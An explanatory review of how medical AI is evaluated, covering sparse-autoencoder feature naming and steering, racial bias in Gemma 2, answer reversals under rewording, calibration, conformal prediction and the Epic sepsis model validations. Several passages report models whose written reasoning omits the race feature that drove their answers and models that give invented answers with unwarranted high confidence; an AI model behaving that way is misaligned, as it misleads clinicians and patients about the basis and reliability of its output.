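MedGemma, a Google model that can read medical images, named MedCLIP's features from the X-rays themselves. By the same test, only two of MedCLIP's original 512 numbers had names that were over 70% accurate, so the autoencoder made the activations easier to interpret. But 70% is not very high when guessing gives 50%. Nine of the 21 successful names also mention oedema, or fluid in the tissue, so some of those features may represent much the same thing.

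Wesp and colleagues had the highest success rate, but their test was also the easiest. They named only the 100 features per model for which the most strongly activating images had the most consistent anatomy. The four wrong names in each question came from randomly chosen features, so telling a head from an abdomen was often enough to choose correctly. Their scans showed only normal anatomy, so the results don't show whether autoencoders find features for disease in these models.

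None of the three teams had clinicians check the names. In the two image studies, MedGemma both proposed the names and tested them, so a wrong name could pass if the model misread a type of image the same way both times.

A feature's name can also be wrong when the model is given a different kind of text or image from the kind the name was based on. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked up the published names of features in Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model from Google. A feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs was active in hospital notes about replacing heart valves. Another, labelled as highway development, was active on words such as "bypass".

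### Changing the activations

A name describes when a feature is active, but not what the feature does. To find out, researchers change its strength and see how the output changes, which is called steering. The simplest way is to add the feature's pattern **d** to the activations, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

**h**′ = **h** + α**d**

Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 using its feature for fluid around the lungs. One report that had originally stated there was no such fluid then described a small amount on the left. A language model compared reports for 7,906 chest X-ray studies before and after steering with many such features. Even the most precise feature changed the intended content and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports did not change, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. When the team strengthened a feature for notifying doctors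 by telephone, one report newly described a collapsed lung.

Ahsan and Wallace used steering to investigate race. They trained a probe on Gemma 2's features to distinguish the discharge summaries of Black and white patients, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature was active on "African American", but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. They strengthened this feature and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller of two models and 80 points in the larger. Strengthening a feature linked to white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. As with the misleading hints in exam questions, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

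This shows that Gemma 2 contains a harmful association that can change its answers. It doesn't show how much the association matters in normal use, because the researchers chose a steering strength that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text readable. To study normal use, they changed only the race stated in a patient's notes. Gemma 2's preference for "yes" over "no" shifted significantly in all five comparisons, though not always against Black patients. Switching off the race features altered that preference by less than 3%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the shift in four of the five comparisons. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be mixed with medical information across many features.

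A concept bottleneck avoids the naming problem by using labelled concepts from the start. Developers train the model to pass information through these concepts, so that people can read a concept's strength and overwrite it. Steerling-8B, a language model that Basu and colleagues also tested, has 33,732 medical concepts. It computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each concept *c* and adds up their contributions:

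strength_c = σ(**w**_c · **h** + b_c)

**f** = Σ_c strength_c **e**_c

where **e**_c is the list of numbers that represents the concept. Suppose a patient's throat swells after a new antibiotic, but the strength for "allergic reaction" is only 0.05. A doctor could set it to 1 and run the model again. This helps only if the answer depends on **f**, and in Steerling-8B it apparently depended on it very little. Of all the concept strengths Basu and colleagues recorded, 99.92% were below 0.01, and they suggest that the model had learned to send information around the concepts.

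### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tried to make the two language models catch the hazards they had missed:

- In Steerling-8B, they overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard.
- In Qwen, they set 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder to their average strength in the hazards Qwen had caught.
- At layer 22 of Qwen, they added the average difference in activations between caught and missed hazards.
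- At layer 23, they added the same kind of difference, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Difference at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
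| Difference at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concepts in Steerling-8B were no more useful than random ones. The best of the five settings for hazard concepts was to switch them off, even though this should have made the model miss more hazards. This fits the explanation that the edits merely disturbed the model's answers.

The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect, and they suggest that later layers compensated. Changing random features had no effect either, so the experiment did not show that this kind of edit could change an answer. The autoencoder was also not very sparse. About 1,455 of its features were active per token, compared with an average of 256 in the MAIRA-2 study, so it may not have separated the concepts well.

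The last method was the best, and would raise the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 of 144 (56%). That gain of 15 is smaller than the gain from the better list of phrases, by which Qwen had already caught about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards. The team calculated the difference from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so the method might work less well on new ones. They report no results for the benign cases, where pushing the model towards an alarm could have produced more false alarms. At a strength of 5, the method did clearly better than a random change, which fixed 3 hazards and lost 9, but the team ran out of computing time before making the same comparison at 10.

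Konrad and colleagues cite this study to argue that access to a model's inner workings should not decide whether a hospital may use it. The evidence is enough to show that detecting a hazard in a model's activations doesn't guarantee a way to fix the model's answers. It more weakly supports Basu and colleagues' suggestion that steering may have fundamental limits.

Later work on X-ray reports was more successful, probably because it chose features by their effects. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, started with about 500 features whose activity differed most between good and bad reports. They switched off one feature at a time, generated new reports for 100 X-rays and counted the errors with an automated scorer. If errors fell, they suppressed the feature, and if errors rose, they strengthened it.

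On 3,314 new X-rays, the combined changes raised a composite quality score in all three models tested, from 31.5 to 33.2, from 33.3 to 35.7 and from 25.0 to 29.2 out of 100. These gains are modest, and no radiologist judged whether the reports had become safer. The features that caused errors differed between the models, so developers would have to repeat the search for each model.

### Answers that change with the wording

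Internal evidence has been more useful for finding out why a model fails. MedGemma 4B answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but no to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?", which means the same thing. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings of them, which a language model checked for equivalent meaning. Between 3% and 37% of the rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the dataset.

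The study then used a sparse autoencoder to examine 158 cases in which rewording a question clearly reversed MedGemma 4B's answer. The strength of feature 3818 at layer 17 often differed greatly between the two wordings. It was 280 to 386 for formal questions and below 50 for most casual ones. "Any evidence of X here?" gave only 68, so the feature was not simply responding to the word "evidence". When the feature was strong, MedGemma tended to answer no.

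To test whether the feature caused the reversals, Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the change in that feature from the model's activations for the reworded question. On average this undid 45% of the shift between yes and no, and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. The same edit had almost no effect on questions whose answers had not changed. The feature is therefore one of several causes of the reversals.

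They also tried switching the feature off for every question, and compared this with software that rewrites each question in a standard form:

| | Questions with at least one changed answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| A similarly active feature off | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Standard wording | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Feature 3818 off and standard wording | 9.2% | 76.1% |

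Standardising the wording of questions achieved about two thirds of the improvement without access to the model's activations, and it could probably achieve more. Two wordings that become the same standard question should get the same answer, so the remaining reversals presumably come from questions that the software failed to standardise.

Consistent answers can also be a sign that a model is ignoring the image, which partly explains the consistency of MedGemma 27B. It changed its answer on only 9.4% of a set of questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 18.2% for the smaller 4B version. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, 85% of the 27B model's answers stayed the same, compared with 66% for the 4B model.

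### Triage failures that depend on the answer format

In an earlier benchmark, language models that had to choose one of four options underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, investigated how much the format contributed to such errors. They gave three small models the same 60 cases with and without an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55% of cases with multiple choice and 72% in free text. Gemma 3 12B did better with multiple choice, getting 82% right compared with 72% in free text. Qwen3-8B also did slightly better with multiple choice, but the difference could be due to chance.

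The team used probes to find where the two formats began to differ. Probes on the patient's description detected emergencies with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher in both formats. This similarity was largely unavoidable, because these models process text from left to right and the multiple-choice instruction came after the description. At the last token before the answer, the AUROC with multiple choice fell to 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen. It fell about as much with free text, so this loss alone can't explain why the format matters.

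The active features at that last token did differ. In the two Gemma models, the 20 strongest features in one format included almost none of the 20 strongest in the other. Most of the features found only with multiple choice responded mainly to the instruction and the answer options, which suggests that the problem arises when the model selects an answer. But editing format-related features in the smaller Gemma changed at most 2 of 60 answers, so the team could not confirm that those features were the cause.

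The most convincing evidence came from changing which letter went with each answer. In 14 cases, the smaller Gemma chose B, to see a doctor within a few weeks, when the right answer was C, to see one within 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers assigned the letters to the same four options in all 23 other possible orders, average accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, almost the same as in free text. Much of this model's apparent failure at triage therefore came from how the test matched letters to options. A hospital that wants to know how well a model handles free-text messages should test it with free-text answers.

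### Using internal evidence in practice

Developers can use named features to decide what to test. MAIRA-2 has a feature for chest tubes, which some models use as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. The feature gives developers a good reason to compare MAIRA-2's reports for patients with and without a tube, though it doesn't show that MAIRA-2 takes this shortcut. They could also weaken the feature and check whether MAIRA-2 still reports a collapsed lung.

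Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to flag cases for a person to review, which would avoid the difficulties of steering. A hospital would first need to test the probe on its own messages, because the study included only 12 hazards in real messages. Even a probe that caught all 12 could have a true sensitivity as low as about 76%. The hospital should also compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the words, which is simpler and may flag the same cases.

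When a fault is known, internal evidence can narrow down where it arises, as it did for reworded questions. The researchers in all these studies had access to the models' weights. A hospital that uses a commercial model through a vendor's interface usually can't record the model's activations, so it would have to ask the vendor to run such tests. The hospital can still reword questions, reorder answer options and change the race stated in a patient's notes to see whether the model's answers change.

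## Validation studies of calibration and uncertainty

A hospital that cannot record a commercial model's activations can still compare the model's predictions with what happened to its patients. If the model gives risks, this comparison should include checking its calibration. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% will turn out to have the condition.

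A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the women would stay in the same order. But a woman whose predicted risk was 90% would now have one of 0.9%, and a surgeon who does the more extensive operation at 10% or above would not do it.

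Smaller calibration errors also matter. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on two million patients in the UK. NICE Framingham ranked patients marginally better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, they would treat 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using Framingham and only 110 using QRISK2, so a health service that chose the model with the higher AUROC would treat almost twice as many men.

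### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure is calibration in the large, which compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. Researchers often report it as the observed number of events divided by the expected number, where 1 is ideal.

A model can get the average right and still be wrong about most patients, for example by overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. To detect this, statisticians fit

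log odds of the event = α + β × log odds of the predicted risk

where the log odds of a risk *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The number β is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when developers fit a complex model to too few patients and it learns random noise. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average. If the statistician fixes β at 1, then α measures calibration in the large on the log-odds scale. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk.

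A calibration plot shows more than the intercept α or the slope β. It plots the observed share of events against the predicted risk, so a well-calibrated model's curve stays close to the diagonal. The curve can stray from the diagonal even when α is near 0 and β is near 1, for instance if the model is wrong only in the middle of the risk range. A reliable plot requires a lot of data, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

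The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (predicted risk − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% contributes 0.49 to the sum if she has the event and 0.09 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better, but what counts as low depends on how common the event is. On a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, a model that gave everyone a risk of 2% would score 0.0196, which looks excellent even though the model couldn't distinguish between patients. The score also mixes calibration with discrimination. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024)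 warns that a miscalibrated model that ranks patients well can score better than a better-calibrated one that ranks them moderately well.

### Correcting the risks

Suppose a hospital finds 200 patients whose predicted risk was 30%, and 24 of them (12%) had the event. A 30% risk implies 60 expected events, so the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.4. The log odds are −0.847 for 30% and −1.992 for 12%, so the hospital can correct these patients' predicted risks by subtracting about 1.15 from their log odds.

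It could then apply the same shift to everyone. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% has log odds of 0, which become −1.15, and her corrected risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.15), or about 24%. This assumes that the slope is right. The 200 patients cannot show whether it is, because they all had the same score. If the true slope were 0.6, the correction would still turn 30% into 12%, but it would change other risks quite differently:

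| Original risk | Corrected risk if the slope is 1 | Corrected risk if the slope is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 24% | 18% |
| 80% | 56% | 34% |

The hospital therefore needs patients with a range of scores before it corrects every score, and it needs more than 200 of them. With 24 events among 200 patients, the true event rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. Even if the calibration slope is exactly 1, the corrected risk for the patient whose predicted risk was 50% could be anywhere from 17% to 33%.

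Recalibration of this kind changes the probability each score represents but not the ranking of patients, so the AUROC stays the same. A hospital that keeps flagging the same patients will also get the same false alarms.

Models often become miscalibrated when they move to a hospital where the condition is more or less common. A model developed at a university hospital with many very sick patients may overestimate risk at a local hospital. But a hospital can't predict the direction of the error just from how common the condition is. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients with chest pain, 31% of whom had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, even though the disease was more common there (44% of 4,888 patients). Its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its calibration slope was only 0.63. Refitting the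 model's weights to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration. Good overall calibration can also hide errors in particular groups, so *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends measuring calibration in key subgroups too.

### The first Epic sepsis model

A vendor's figures can differ widely from a hospital's, as they did for Epic's first sepsis model. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

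In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test at the University of Michigan, covering 38,455 hospital stays. (Both later worked on the validation of Epic's second version in four health systems.) The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. It therefore caught 843, which gives

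sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The other 6,128 alerts were false, about seven for each true one. The Michigan team also found the model's calibration poor.

Epic replied that the study used a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. This is a weak defence. Michigan's own hospital committee had chosen 6 for its real alerts, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model would have missed even more septic patients than the two thirds it already missed. The AUROC of 0.63 also covers all thresholds, so the choice of 6 cannot explain it.

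In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These were septic patients who triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly. Earlier treatment might have saved some of their lives, but they account for only one alert in 38.

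A better explanation for the gap is that Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (Malcom), Singh explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and counted its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

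When Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, it told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition". Epic had adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, which it said had not existed when it developed the first model. Experts do disagree about the definition, and Dutta and colleagues showed with the second version that the choice can change the AUROC considerably. But a hospital buys a sepsis alert to learn something its clinicians don't yet know, and a definition based on clinicians' actions cannot test whether the alert provides that.

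In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They calculated the first model's results three times, each time counting only scores from before a certain point.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
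| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of septic patients' stays, at least one order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The same model could therefore appear very good or no better than chance, depending on the cutoff time used in the evaluation. The drop in performance with earlier cutoffs is probably due partly to how little information the record contains early in a stay and partly to the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input.

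Results also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did.

In 2026 Patel, Crusco and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the independent tests of Epic's models. For the sepsis model, they found three studies covering 11 sites and 922,754 encounters, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic's stated range begins above that interval. Their results for four other Epic tools were mixed:

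| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC from independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

There is less evidence behind the sepsis figure than the number of patients suggests. Nine of the 11 sites came from the nine-hospital study. The other two were both the University of Michigan during overlapping periods, so many of the same stays probably count twice. The interval of 0.61 to 0.70 describes the average across sites, not the range a single hospital can expect. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Most of the studies in the review reported no calibration measures, so Patel and colleagues could not say whether any of these models gives accurate risks.

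### The current version

Epic's response to the meta-analysis, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, was that it mostly covered first-generation models. For sepsis this is correct, as all three studies tested version 1. Epic pointed instead to the 2026 validation of version 2 by Wong and colleagues, who ran both versions on the same patients in four health systems:

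| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 1's had fallen to 0.47 on this test in Michigan, so the improvement is real and concerns what matters most. But all four systems had first adjusted version 2 to their own past patients, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better design and how much from local training.

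The alerts were live, which could have distorted these figures. A nurse who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The silent test by Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem, and its AUROC and positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity (20%) were both within the range of the four systems. The live alerts therefore probably didn't distort the results much.

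The sensitivity of 60% is more misleading because it leaves out some septic patients. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed 30% of septic patients at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave a usable warning for about 42% of all septic patients. At Emory, where the rule removed about 10%, the same calculation would give about 54%.

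Calibration remains poor. Dutta and colleagues treated the scores as risks and found an average gap of 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. This gap is large given that only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, and a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a smaller one. Even among the few patients with the highest scores, fewer than half had sepsis. A hospital could correct the calibration by replacing each score with the share of its own patients with that score who had sepsis. This would give clinicians a risk they could interpret, but it would not remove the false alerts.

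Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce their number. Wong and colleagues recommend such strategies, but results from Tufts Medicine in Boston are a reason for caution. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that version 2, without local training, had an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay but only 0.62 per prediction, and that it fell to 0.53 when alerts were muted for eight hours. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, and muting then suppresses the later, well-timed alert.

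The AUROC of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found per prediction over a similar eight-hour period. Local training may explain part of the difference. The Tufts team also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the higher rate of sepsis in the first hours could not raise the model's score. Whichever method is fairer, a hospital that mutes alerts should measure accuracy with the muting in place.

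The evidence against the first model and the evidence for version 2 each apply only to the version studied, so hospitals still running the first model can't rely on the favourable evidence. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running the first model, compared with 95 on version 2.

### Uncertainty about one patient

Calibration describes groups of patients, so it doesn't establish whether a particular patient has sepsis. A patient's score also doesn't show how many similar patients were in the developers' data. A score of 50% could mean that the data contained thousands of similar patients, half of whom had sepsis. It could also mean that the data contained almost none, and the network's calculation happened to produce a number near 50%.

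Many classifiers produce a number between 0 and 1 for each possible diagnosis, and software often displays the highest as the model's "confidence". This number is only as reliable as its calibration, and a network can assign high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data. Developers can improve on this mainly by reporting a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, and by withholding the answer in doubtful cases.

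Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets with a guaranteed error rate. It works with any model, and the most common version has four steps:

1. Collect patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training, say 99 of them.
2. For each patient, subtract the model's probability for the true diagnosis from 1. The result is high if the model found the truth surprising.
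3. Sort the 99 results and find the cutoff. For sets that contain the truth 90% of the time, it is the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose own result is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.8, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2. For a breathless patient with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for heart failure and 0.15 for a clot in the lung, the list would include pneumonia and heart failure.

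The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%, and whenever it is, her list contains the true diagnosis. In general, with *n* patients and a permitted error rate of α,

P(the list contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

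Nothing in the argument requires the model to be accurate or calibrated. A bad model simply produces long lists.

But the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients are typical, and the lists contain the right diagnosis for 882 of them (98%). The other 100 have an unusual form of the disease, and the lists contain the right diagnosis for only 18. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 lists are right, which is the promised 90%. But the doctor of a patient with the unusual form would also see "90%", when the chance that the patient's list is right is only 18%.

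A guarantee that holds across all patients can still fail those with a rare condition. In a hospital where 3% of patients have sepsis, software that listed only "no sepsis" for every patient would be right 97% of the time. It would satisfy a 90% guarantee and miss every septic patient. Developers can prevent this by calculating a separate cutoff from septic patients alone, which extends the 90% guarantee to them. They can do the same for age groups or hospitals if each group has enough patients, but no method can guarantee the rate for every individual, because each has a unique combination of features. The guarantee also lapses if the hospital's patient population no longer matches the patients used to calculate the cutoff.

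Abstention means the model gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, uses a conformal method for this. If a patient's data differ too much from the training data, it labels the case indeterminate instead of giving a score.

Letting a model abstain when it is uncertain usually raises its accuracy on the remaining cases, so that figure needs careful interpretation. For example, a model that is right about 900 of 1,000 patients might abstain on the 200 least certain cases, which include 60 of its 100 errors. Its accuracy on the other 800 rises from 90% to 95%, but clinicians get no advice on 200 patients, probably the ones they most wanted help with. A hospital should ask how often the model abstains and how those patients fared. It should also ensure that staff don't take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

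### Confidence in language models

A language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage. That percentage is generated text, like a written rationale, so answers the model rates at "90%" are not necessarily correct 90% of the time. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as a confidence score.

To test calibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and answers 40 with 80% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gap is 20 points in both groups. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by group size, which is also 20 points here.

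Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested language models on 500 medical questions and added wording that made the clinical picture less certain. A well-calibrated model would have become less confident as the questions became harder. Accuracy fell, but confidence didn't fall accordingly. When the correct answer was unavailable, some models abstained, while others kept giving invented answers with high confidence. A clinic that relies on a model to abstain when it can't answer correctly would need to test that particular model.

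*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about medical images, with systematic overconfidence across several families of models and three sets of questions. Larger models were generally more accurate but not better calibrated, so a hospital can't assume that a larger model will fix the problem. Changing the prompt didn't reliably improve calibration either, whether the researchers asked the models to state their confidence or measured agreement between repeated answers. The researchers compared prompts on fairly small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, so this result may not hold for the largest ones.

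Agreement between repeated answers does not guarantee that they are correct, because a model that largely ignores the X-ray, as MedGemma 27B seemed to, can be consistently wrong.

A hospital can recalibrate a language model's confidence as it would any other score. In the example with 100 questions, it would display 75% instead of 95%, and 60% instead of 80%. The calibration error on those questions would fall to zero, but the scores would still do little to help a clinician tell right answers from wrong ones, because accuracy differs by only 15 points between the two confidence levels. If a model gives 95% confidence for nearly every answer, recalibration changes that number but still leaves nearly every answer with the same score. The hospital should therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, for instance with an AUROC.

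### What a clinician should ask for

Before relying on a score, a clinician should ask for a calibration plot from her own hospital that states how many patients it includes. If 3% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, a plot with 200 septic patients requires almost 7,000 encounters. Large hospital systems reach that number within weeks, but the two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had a combined 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, so together they would need most of a year to reach 200. Until then, calibration in the large is a reasonable start. If the software's score isn't meant as a probability, the hospital should say so on the screen and show what share of patients with similar scores had the condition.

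She should also ask how the hospital defined the outcome, when it stopped counting scores, and which patients it left out. For a sepsis model, the figures should use only scores from before anyone ordered antibiotics or cultures. An exclusion rule like the one about first-hour blood counts can remove almost a third of the cases.

Finally, she needs the sensitivity, positive predictive value and number of alerts per shift at the threshold the hospital uses, with its muting rules switched on. She should ask who chose the threshold and why. Dutta and colleagues highlighted a threshold of 9 because it gave the best statistical balance of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues advise against choosing thresholds this way because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is almost never true in medicine. They explain that a threshold of 10% for ADNEX means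 accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that removes a cancer.

The same reasoning gives a way to judge whether an alert is worth having, called net benefit. With *n* patients and a threshold risk of *t*,

net benefit = (true alerts / *n*) − (false alerts / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

If the staff at Michigan in 2021 had thought one caught case worth nine false alarms, *t* would be 10%. The first Epic model's 6,128 false alerts would offset 681 of its 843 true ones, leaving a benefit equal to 162 cases caught without any false alarms. If they had thought a case worth only four false alarms, the false alerts would offset 1,532 true ones, and the hospital would have done better without the model. If only the 183 patients without prompt antibiotics count as a benefit, the result is negative even at nine to one. Version 2 has a better ratio of true to false alerts, but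 Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. That condition may hold when an alert prompts a nurse to look at the patient again, but not when it commits her to giving a large dose of fluid.

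## Reviews of failure cases and subgroup performance

A sepsis alert that catches 60% of septic patients could be catching 80% of the men and 40% of the women, even if its AUROC for the whole hospital looks fine. To find failures that an average hides, reviewers can read the model's errors one at a time and look for something they have in common. This can reveal problems nobody thought to measure, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate. Statisticians can also calculate the results separately for defined groups of patients, which does give a rate, but only for groups that someone has thought of and recorded.

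### Failures hidden inside a diagnosis

The label "collapsed lung" covers patients whose X-rays look different and who face very different levels of danger. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data that contain such unrecognised subsets. A model can fail badly on one of these subsets with little effect on its average performance.

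A radiologist reviewed the errors made by a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. She then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not given |
| With a chest drain (80%) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 60% |

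The network had learned to use the drain as a shortcut, so it did worse on untreated patients, whose lives are in danger, than on treated ones. Serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones, so an average tends to hide the failures that matter most. If a model detects the disease in 76 of 80 treated patients and 12 of 20 untreated ones, its overall sensitivity is 88%, but its sensitivity for untreated patients is only 60%.

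Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden subsets. In the first, an expert lists the subtypes of a disease in advance and labels the test set accordingly. This showed that a hip-fracture model that caught 98% of 643 fractures caught only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. The method can't find a subtype that the expert leaves off the list. In the second, a reviewer examines the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the collapsed lungs. This needs no list, but it depends on what the reviewer notices, and a rare subtype may not appear among the errors at all.

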